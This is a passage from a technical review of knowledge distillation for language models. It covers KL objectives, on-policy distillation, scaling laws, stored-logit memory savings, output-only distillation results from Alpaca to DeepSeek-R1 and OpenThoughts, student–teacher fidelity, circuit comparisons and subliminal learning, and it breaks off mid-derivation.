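*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, recommends the opposite. Distilling a model with 1.82 billion parameters into one with 546 million gave a cross-entropy on real text of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL (lower is better). The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because cross-entropy on real text rises sharply when a model gives very low probability to something a person wrote. It therefore favours the forward-KL student, which spreads its probability more widely, as perplexity did in the translation experiment. A user who reads one answer at a time may well prefer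 the reverse-KL student. The choice would not matter for a student large enough to copy its teacher exactly, because both divergences would then be zero.

### Letting the student write

Reverse KL weights answers by the student's probabilities, so the natural way to estimate it is to let the student write and then examine what it wrote. This is on-policy distillation ("policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a system's way of choosing actions). One training step goes as follows:

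1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads that response and computes, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The loss compares the two models at each position.
4. The training software adjusts the student to narrow the gap.

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the default loss as the reverse KL at each token, summed over the response and averaged over the responses the student writes. Training on its own responses helps the student learn from its mistakes. Suppose a student solving a maths problem writes "7 × 8 = 54". A fixed training set of correct solutions doesn't contain that line, so it doesn't specifically teach the student to avoid the error or how to continue after it. On-policy training penalises the wrong token directly. If the student gave "54" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.01,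 that token contributes log(0.6/0.01) ≈ 4.1 to the loss. Averaged over many responses, these single-token terms give the reverse KL, so a trainer can use the teacher's probability for just the token the student chose.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tested the idea in several setups, including one where the teacher and student were the same size. The teacher was a copy of Google's FLAN-T5 Large with extra training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and it solved 20.5% of the test problems. The student was the same model without that training and began at 14.4%. Distilled students outperformed their teacher, and the on-policy versions did best. Because the models were the same size, the test separates the effect of on-policy text from that of a bigger teacher, but it does not measure compression. Both models are also weak by current standards.

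The method has since become common. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models* reports that on-policy distillation outperformed training on fixed text both in its own work and in that of the company Thinking Machines, and describes making it efficient at that scale as a hard engineering problem. In 2026 developers have used it in several ways:

- **Combining specialists.** Each prompt goes to a teacher that is strong in its subject, and one student learns from all of them. Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) uses on-policy distillation across several domains.
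- **Avoiding repeated reinforcement learning.** *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) improved a 12-billion-parameter translation model this way and distilled the gains into smaller ones. The students came close to small models that had gone through the full training themselves but did not consistently match them.
- **Agents and self-distillation.** Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace its spread to agents that act over many steps and to models that serve as their own teachers.

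The drawback is the added computation, because the student's text changes as it learns and the teacher has to keep scoring new responses until training ends. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that it is often better to train on a stored set of responses from the student, which the teacher would need to score only once.

### When a larger teacher stops helping

Busbridge and colleagues tried to predict how good a student would be before training it. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, using up to 512 billion tokens, and varied the size and training of teachers and students separately. The students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities, with no hard labels.

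Busbridge and colleagues kept the temperature at 1, which had produced the best students. Kim and Rush had also found 1 best, so the high temperatures that helped in the 2015 digit experiments seem to matter little for text. One likely reason is that the next word in a sentence is often uncertain, so a good teacher already spreads its probability over several words. Busbridge and colleagues suspect instead that earlier studies favoured higher temperatures because they reused data.

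The law they fitted has this form:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the cross-entropy of the student and teacher on held-out text, N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants. The factor g grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and beyond some point the second rises more than the first falls, so the student gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. The fitted law predicts student losses to within about 1%.

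The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for longer can be interchangeable with a larger one trained for less. The gap between teacher and student is more a difference in ability than in parameter count. The measurements also suggest that small students struggled most to match the teacher where it was most confident.

The best teacher depends on the student. Distilling a student with 198 million parameters beat ordinary training with every teacher tested. With a student of 1.82 billion parameters, distillation won only when the teacher was among those trained with the most computation. If the computing budget must also cover training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

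Busbridge and colleagues find that when someone needs only one small model and has no teacher, it is better to train the small model directly, because training a teacher first takes more compute than it saves. Distillation works better if a teacher already exists or will serve many students, and if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough data, ordinary training always matches distillation. Researchers with an open-weight teacher meet the first condition, since somebody else has already trained it.

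The study is seriously limited because its law predicts how well a student models text, which may not reflect how well it solves problems. The models learned little about reasoning from this kind of web text, and most scored near chance on school maths and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

### Keeping the teacher out of memory

The simplest way to train on a teacher's probabilities is to load both models and run them side by side, which takes a lot of memory. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, a paper from Multiverse Computing, a company that makes compressed models. They distilled Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into a cut-down version with about 3.2 billion parameters. Training on passages of 8,192 tokens used up to 103 GB of the 141 GB of usable memory on one Nvidia H200 GPU. The weights alone of a 70-billion-parameter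 teacher would fill that GPU's memory.

The alternative is to run the teacher once, save its probabilities and train the student from the file. Saving every probability is impractical. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each position takes roughly 129 KB, and Busbridge and colleagues calculate that their web data set of about two trillion tokens would take 260 petabytes. Ryskulov and colleagues save only the 100 largest probabilities at each position. At 4 bytes for each probability and 4 for each token's ID, that takes 800 bytes, compared with about 524 KB for a full vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

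| One training step, 8,192 tokens | Teacher in memory | Top 100 from a file |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 103 GB | 78 GB |
| Time | 25.9 s | 18.5 s |

After the teacher, the student's table of scores takes up the most memory, with one entry for every vocabulary token at every position. For 32,768 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 131,072, a single copy at 16 bits takes 8.6 GB, and the standard calculation holds several. Ryskulov and colleagues compute the loss for one slice of the text at a time, keep one number per position, discard the slice and recompute it when they need the gradient. This cut peak memory use at 8,192 tokens to 58 GB and let them train on 32,768 tokens with one GPU.

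Multiverse's claim to match ordinary distillation has little evidence behind it. The profiling runs lasted 15 steps, and the paper tests only one teacher–student pair. It compares the two methods by training loss and gives no benchmark scores for a student trained each way. Other research also gives reasons for caution. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Samsung, proves that keeping only the top probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and proposes saving a random sample of tokens instead. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping only the top 128 raised the student's loss by 0.11, although giving the real next token 30% of the weight in the loss removed nearly all of that increase. Their students were trained from scratch, while Multiverse's inherited much from the teacher before distillation began, so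 it may be less sensitive to the missing low probabilities.

Ryskulov and colleagues also repeated DistilBERT's comparison of loss terms. The student scored 28% on MMLU when trained only to match hidden states, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 59.9% when trained only to match probabilities, and 60.6% when trained to match both.

### What each method needs

The owner of a closed model may return a few probabilities along with the text. An undated forum post, *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, notes that OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, compared with the 100 that Multiverse stores. The post adds that probabilities are tied to a vocabulary, so they can't be compared directly when the teacher and student split text into different tokens. Researchers are working on ways around this, such as SimCT, which is cited in *A Formula-Driven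 Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

Training on the teacher's text avoids both problems but gives the student less information. When Busbridge and colleagues trained small students on only the teacher's most likely token, the students became overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their probabilities implied. Students trained on the full probabilities were not overconfident.

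| Method | Least the teacher must supply | Same vocabulary? | When the teacher runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying layers and matching hidden states, as in DistilBERT | Weights | Yes | Throughout training |
| Word-level distillation with forward KL | Full probabilities on a fixed text | Yes | Throughout training |
| Stored-logit distillation | Top 100 or so probabilities on a fixed text | Yes | Once |
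| On-policy distillation, exact reverse KL | Full probabilities on the student's text | Yes | Throughout training |
| On-policy distillation, estimated reverse KL | The probability of each token the student wrote | Yes | Throughout training |
| Sequence-level distillation | Text | No | Once |

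## How good are students trained only on a teacher's text?

Output-only distillation is sequence-level distillation with a chatbot as the teacher. It works on closed models because it needs nothing from them except answers:

1. Choose prompts. These can come from public question sets, from conversations that users have posted online, or from a language model that writes new questions in the style of a few examples.
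2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers.
3. Filter the answers, for example by removing refusals, broken output and duplicates.
4. Fine-tune an open-weight model on what remains.

Step 4 uses the same loss as any other language-model training:

loss = −Σⱼ log q(yⱼ | prompt, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here yⱼ is the j-th token of the teacher's answer and q is the student's probability for it. If the teacher answers "heads" to a coin toss, the student learns to answer "heads" but not that the teacher rated "tails" just as likely. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" describes this training better than "distillation", because the 2015 distillation method matched the teacher's probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) treats training on text and matching probabilities as one idea with different training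 signals.

### Alpaca and GPT4All

Stanford researchers made the recipe famous in March 2023 with *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that academics struggled to study chatbots' faults because they had no easily accessible model that came close to OpenAI's. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of strong models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers took 175 instructions and answers written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write more instructions like them and answer those too. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

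Five of Alpaca's developers then compared its answers with its teacher's without knowing which was which, on tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues warned that this test was small and that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has not been correct since 1974. The team limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models. They later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and weak content filters.

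Nomic AI followed within weeks. As Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues describe in *GPT4All* (2023), it collected about a million answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo in one week, then discarded refusals, malformed answers and very short ones. It removed one of its three prompt sources entirely because so many of the prompts got one-word replies. This left 437,605 prompt-answer pairs. Nomic froze LLaMA 7B's weights and trained a small set of added ones, which takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The project cost about $800 in GPU rental and $500 in API fees, and Nomic published a 4-bit version that people could run on their own computers.

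Anand and colleagues also scored dozens of open models on seven tests, mostly multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning and school science. The original LLaMA 7B averaged 61.0, and GPT4All, built from it, averaged 60.3. Alpaca averaged 62.5, while its teacher, text-davinci-003, averaged 75.7. On these tests, Alpaca closed only about a tenth of the gap between LLaMA and the teacher, although the blind comparison had not shown a gap between Alpaca and the teacher.

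### A false promise?

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) investigated this mismatch in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted on the site ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the best student with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated the student's answer as equal or better about 70% of the time.

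On automatic tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, broad imitation left the students no better than their base models on any benchmark, and sometimes worse. The pattern is clearest on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
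| 6,000 short factual questions, with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |
| *ChatGPT itself* | *31* | *31* |

Training on the 6,000 questions, which imitated the style of the test, closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Training on the broad conversations lowered the score. Part of that drop may be due to format, since the test counts only exact matches and the students had learned to answer conversationally. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected a tension between chat-style training data and the benchmarks.

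The crowd workers missed the gap because the students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning algorithm in ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content entirely wrong. The human evaluation also left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably.

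Larger base models improved the scores much more than extra imitation data did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities from pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use the abilities it already has. They added that teaching a student answers it has no basis for knowing may train it to guess. But they tested only simple ways of collecting data and acknowledged that better ones might work.

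### Teachers that show their working

Late in 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, often checking and correcting their work. On a set of 2024 mathematics contest problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens for its whole response. The extra text greatly helps output-only distillation because it shows the student how the teacher reached its answer. The answer alone can contain very little information. On the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which gives the student at most about 10 bits.

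In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 along with six students, which were open Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The table compares the students with R1, two closed models that did not use long reasoning, and a model that DeepSeek trained without a teacher. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

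| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | undisclosed | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| R1 student, Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, Llama | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1 student, Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
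| R1 student, Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 student, Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student got within about 7 points of R1 on AIME with a twentieth of the parameters. The students' results were uneven across subjects. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but only half as high on programming, and it was well behind on the science questions. Only the 70-billion-parameter student matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on those questions. DeepSeek did not report scores for the base models before distillation, so the table does not show how much each student gained from it.

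DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, the method that had produced R1, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward when its final answer is correct. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base this way for over 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 25.6 points lower than the distilled model on AIME and trailed it on every other test. Distillation is therefore much the better of the two methods for a group that can already download R1. A group that had to create the teacher would also have to count that cost, and DeepSeek estimates that turning its base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000. DeepSeek did not try reinforcement learning on the distilled students, though it expected this to improve them substantially.

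### How many examples does a student need?

DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, but Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got surprisingly good results with 1,000. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a reasoning trace for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They then dropped badly formatted questions and any that two Qwen models could already solve, and picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

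The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with "budget forcing", which makes the model think longer by replacing the stop marker with the word "Wait" whenever it tries to stop reasoning. Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0%.

The choice of examples seemed to matter a great deal. On AIME 2024, training on a thousand questions drawn at random gave 36.7%, and a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the model before this training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap between the full set and the selected thousand is a single problem, or 3.3 points. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one. On MATH-500, an easier test with 500 problems, every version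 of the data gave between 90% and 93%, compared with 84% before this training.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, studied the same pipeline one step at a time, in more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on it and averaged its scores on maths, coding and science tests. Several results went against common practice:

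- The source of the questions mattered a lot. With R1 writing all the answers, the best and worst sets of coding questions gave students whose averages across all the tests were 17 points apart.
- Using the two best sources beat mixing sixteen, by about 5 points in the case of code.
- No method of filtering out bad answers clearly beat keeping them all.
- Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as using more questions, so a fixed pool of questions can yield far more data.
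- Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests.

The finding about bad answers fits with s1, where an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. Students seem to learn how to work through a problem even when the teacher's answer is wrong.

Guha and colleagues then scaled the best recipe up to 1.2 million examples. Their student, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 across twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Some of that lead depends on who did the testing. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's figure reduces OpenThinker3's lead on that test from 20.5 points to 4.6.

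Unlike s1, OpenThoughts found that more data kept helping. Its successive 7-billion-parameter students scored 14.3% on AIME 2024 with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million, though the recipe also improved between versions. The set of about a million included data from Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce R1.

### Why 2025 looked so different from 2023

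Results for students trained only on a teacher's text conflict less than they seem to. Gudibande and colleagues found that students learned little beyond style, but two years later students were beating GPT-4o at contest mathematics.

The strength of the base model accounts for some of the difference. The 17,000 examples that took a 7-billion-parameter student to only 14.3% on AIME came from Bespoke Labs. Muennighoff and colleagues list the company's 32-billion-parameter student, also trained on 17,000 examples, at 63.3%. Different groups ran the two tests, but differences in testing are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pre-training text already contained a great deal of reasoning and that their 1,000 examples merely activated the skill. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, saying that the s1 result reveals an ability "latent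 in pretrained weights". The experiment cannot establish this, because s1 began from a Qwen model that had already gone through instruction training, and because nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text the model was trained on. To rule out earlier exposure to reasoning models' output, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, released before the first reasoning models. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

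This account agrees with the 2023 paper, which argued that a student can only bring out what its base model already contains. LLaMA 7B contained much less than Qwen2.5-32B.

The kind of training data also changed between 2023 and 2025. A ChatGPT answer about actor-critic algorithms shows a student model how an expert explanation is laid out but conveys little of the knowledge behind it. A worked solution shows the procedure, which is most of what a student needs in mathematics, and a student that has learned to check each step will catch some of its own errors. Imitating the teacher gave better answers in 2025 than in 2023, when it produced confident mistakes, because the imitated text now included checking.

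Finally, the 2025 students took tests that closely resembled their training data. DeepSeek, s1 and OpenThoughts trained their students mainly on mathematics, code and science, and tested them on the same subjects. In the 2023 paper's terms, this is imitation of a specific skill, which also worked in 2023. OpenThoughts included one rather different test, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard questions written by specialists. OpenThinker3 scored 10.2% on it, lower than the 12.7% scored by a model with no reasoning training.

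### Measurements from 2026

Several 2026 papers measure how much the teacher's reasoning adds when the student and the questions stay the same. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on output from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the student scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning traces. The starting score is so low that some of the gain probably came from learning to set out an answer at all. On the harder MATH problems, the student scored 11.25% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on traces, a much smaller advantage.

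Closed models do not always provide their reasoning, however. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, returns only its final response. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a separate model to write plausible reasoning for each of Luna's responses. Adding this reasoning to the student's training text raised its scores by 8.93 points on GSM8K and 6.40 on MATH-500. Because the questions, responses and student were the same in both runs, this is good evidence that written-out steps help. It does not show how much of the gain came from Luna, since another model wrote the reasoning.

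Training on short answers can also make a student worse. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) used a closed teacher whose responses averaged 247 tokens, and all four students fine-tuned on these responses gradually wrote shorter answers. The paper tracks scores through training for only one closed-teacher pairing. In that pairing, the fine-tuned student scored below the original model from the start and ended near zero, while students that learned on-policy held steady or improved slightly. This is probably because modern small models already reason at length, and imitating a terse teacher trains them to stop. An Alpaca-style recipe that worked for LLaMA in 2023 can therefore make a newer student worse.

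The benefit also depends heavily on the task and the method. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) taught Qwen3-4B from the text of GPT-5.2's chat version, using several methods in which the student learns from feedback on its own writing. The best method raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 24.2% to 65.0%, and the weakest raised it by 3.4 points. Even the best method raised scores by less than 2 points on the three tests outside mathematics (science, health advice and following instructions). The student's thinking mode was switched off, so part of the gain on mathematics may be an ability it already had.

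A student can improve greatly at a narrow task with little training data. *PassNet* (2026) tests models on writing compiler passes, small programs that rewrite a neural network's calculations to run faster. Fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B on 3,899 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts raised its score from 0.139 to 0.371, while frontier models reached 0.410. This closed about 86% of the gap, but only on the task the student was trained for. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested a range of logic and reasoning tasks and found several, including spotting formal fallacies, where training on a teacher's worked reasoning helped little. On some tasks, at least one student scored lower after training than before. A stronger teacher helped on tasks where distillation worked but made no consistent difference on the others.

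All of these studies stop once distillation ends, but a company building a competitive model goes on to reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measured students after that stage. Qwen2.5 models scored the same whether or not they had first gone through distillation. The paper suggests that the test may be unable to detect a benefit because these models improve during reinforcement learning even when the rewards are unrelated to correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B did do better after reinforcement learning if it had first been distilled on full reasoning traces from closed models and the prompts forced it to begin by thinking.

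Two practitioners argue that distillation adds only modestly to the final performance of the largest open models. Both were responding to claims that Chinese laboratories owe their progress to distilling American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes training on a frontier model's output as a sample-efficient way to start a model reasoning, but denies that it is the main source of those laboratories' progress. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Lambert says developers use it mostly early on, with around a million prompts, to start a model reasoning or to enter a new subject. Much more work follows, and distillation's share of the final performance has shrunk as reinforcement learning has grown. Lambert also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, as OpenThoughts had found with QwQ, which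 makes access to the top closed models less important.

Neither piece reports an experiment, and both are about companies that can afford large-scale reinforcement learning. A university group usually can't, and may stop after fine-tuning. DeepSeek's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter base model is closer to the choice such a group faces. In that comparison, training on the teacher's text gave a 25-point advantage on AIME.

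## Can a distilled model stand in for the large one in research?

A researcher who cannot run DeepSeek-R1 can run one of the small student models distilled from it, but can safely apply the findings to R1 only if the student resembles the teacher in the respect under study. Test scores are a poor guide to this because they measure accuracy, which is how often a model is right, rather than fidelity, which is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, including the wrong ones. Two models that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of inputs if their mistakes don't overlap.

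Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity by the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions and by top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs on which both models rate the same answer most likely. High agreement alone proves little, since accurate models tend to agree whether or not one learned from the other. For example, a model that is 95% accurate and one that is 75% accurate must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained control students, using the same procedure with a different teacher. Only agreement above the control's level shows that a student learned something specific to its teacher.

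### How closely do students match?

In the easiest test, the teacher was a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images, and the student had the same design. After training on the teacher's predictions for hundreds of thousands of images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

Larger networks copied their teachers much less closely. Stanton and colleagues tested ResNet-56, a deeper image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Teacher and student again had the same design, so an exact copy was possible in principle, but agreement stayed below 80% even with extra synthetic images. When there was little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the student fails to copy the teacher. With five ResNet-56 networks as a combined teacher, the best recipe reached 86% agreement. Control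 students, which had learned from a different teacher, often agreed with the combined one nearly as well.

The gap between student and teacher appeared even when the two networks were identical, so the student's size does not explain it. It also appeared with another architecture, a larger image collection and film reviews, so the type of network or data does not explain it either. Extra data raised agreement only slightly. Students failed to match the teacher even on the examples they were trained on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training data after 300 passes and on 83% after 5,000.

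A perfect solution existed, namely the teacher's own weights, but the training procedure kept settling on a worse one. Stanton and colleagues showed this by starting the student part of the way there:

starting weights = λ × (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights)

The student matched the teacher closely only when it started near the teacher's final weights, which requires access to those weights. With λ at 0.25 or below, the student started too far away and still disagreed with the teacher on many inputs after training. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference (77.1% agreement on test images, against 77.2% without them).

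*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly revises this picture. Across several dataset sizes, students that matched their teacher more closely also gained more from distillation, though none matched it completely. Fidelity is therefore useful even when the only goal is a good student.

A distilled model has more room to diverge from its teacher when it acts over many steps. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on records of Claude fixing software bugs. The student used every kind of action that Claude used, but shared only 20.4% of Claude's "tool signatures" in successful runs and 19.3% in failed ones, a difference too small to show that copying the teacher's procedure helped. Style seems to transfer better. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that students reproduce their teacher's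 characteristic sequences of parts of speech, although overlap in the actual words is an unreliable sign of which model taught them.

### What survives inside a student?

A student can also reach the same answers as its teacher through a different internal process, which matters to anyone who studies how models work. Most direct comparisons use GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student of the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers. Hugging Face made DistilGPT-2 much as it had made DistilBERT, starting from a copy of roughly every other layer of the teacher. Researchers mostly compare attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A group of components that together perform a task is called a circuit.

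Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, looked for two well-studied GPT-2 circuits in its distilled student, DistilGPT-2. One predicts the recipient's name in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. GPT-2 rated the right name as more likely than the other name in 94.8% of cases, but DistilGPT-2 did so in only 35.2%, below the 50% expected by chance. The student may have learned to favour whichever name appears more often, though the researchers did not test this. The other circuit completes a range of years with a later year. The student was right 87.3% of the time against the teacher's 94.0%, and a head in its layer 4 attended to almost the same tokens as the teacher's comparison head in layer 9.

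In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) traced how the same two models continue a series of numbers scattered through a text. They disabled one head at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's lead over a wrong one disappeared.

| What the head does | Teacher's head | Lead lost | Student's head | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
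| Carries them to the end of the text | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Finds the number to continue from | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student had also merged the work of two of the teacher's layers into one and dropped a head that detected repeated items. It relied much more on each remaining part, which made it more fragile. Haskins and Adams found the same fragility when they compared Llama 3.1 8B with a 4-billion-parameter student, so a researcher who tests a student for robustness will probably underestimate the teacher's robustness.

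The student most likely received the three heads in the table when Hugging Face copied layers from the teacher, and training left them largely in place. All three heads kept their number within the layer, which would happen by chance about once in 1,700 cases. Spreading six layers evenly over twelve also pairs the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9 with the student's 2, 3 and 4, as in the table. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the layer-9 head as "remapped" into the student's layer 4, but copying is a simpler explanation. Comparing the heads' weights would show whether they were copied. If they were, we could learn little from these results about students that start from another model and are trained only on the teacher's text.

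Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how well a student's mechanisms align with its teacher's. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.92 out of 1 on the names task, even though the paper's measurements imply that DistilGPT-2, the student, prefers the wrong name on average. A high score therefore doesn't show that a student can stand in for its teacher.

For reasoning models the evidence is more indirect. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after distillation from R1. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the internal activity of two models into one shared set of features. Most features were common to both versions, but the distilled versions had gained new ones, including some that are active when the model expresses doubt about its last step or checks a calculation. Strengthening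 one such feature made a distilled model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" several times. Because the study compared Qwen models only with their own distilled versions, it shows what distillation added but leaves open whether R1 reasons with similar features.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, give a reason to be careful about using distilled models as stand-ins. They trained students of at most a billion parameters on long solutions from three small reasoning models. The students wrote "wait" and rechecked their work as their teachers did, but solved only 13.9% of a set of mathematics problems on average, down from 26.9% before this training. Many got stuck in loops. When Kim and colleagues removed a small set of directions from the weight changes from training, at most a tenth of the reflective words remained and accuracy recovered to 24.7%.

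Researchers can deliberately train a student model to use mechanisms similar to its teacher's. In *Circuit Distillation* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama student learns to match chosen attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. This requires the teacher's weights, so it helps researchers who lack hardware but not those who lack access to the weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

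A distilled model can also match the original more closely than a researcher expects. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), they told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, and it too came to prefer owls. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code or written reasoning.

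Cloud and colleagues explain this by the shared starting model, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let θ be the starting weights and θ + d the teacher's weights after a small change d that gives it the trait. Let J be the matrix that records how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd. A student that starts at θ and takes one training step of size η, to reduce half the squared difference, changes its weights by η JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

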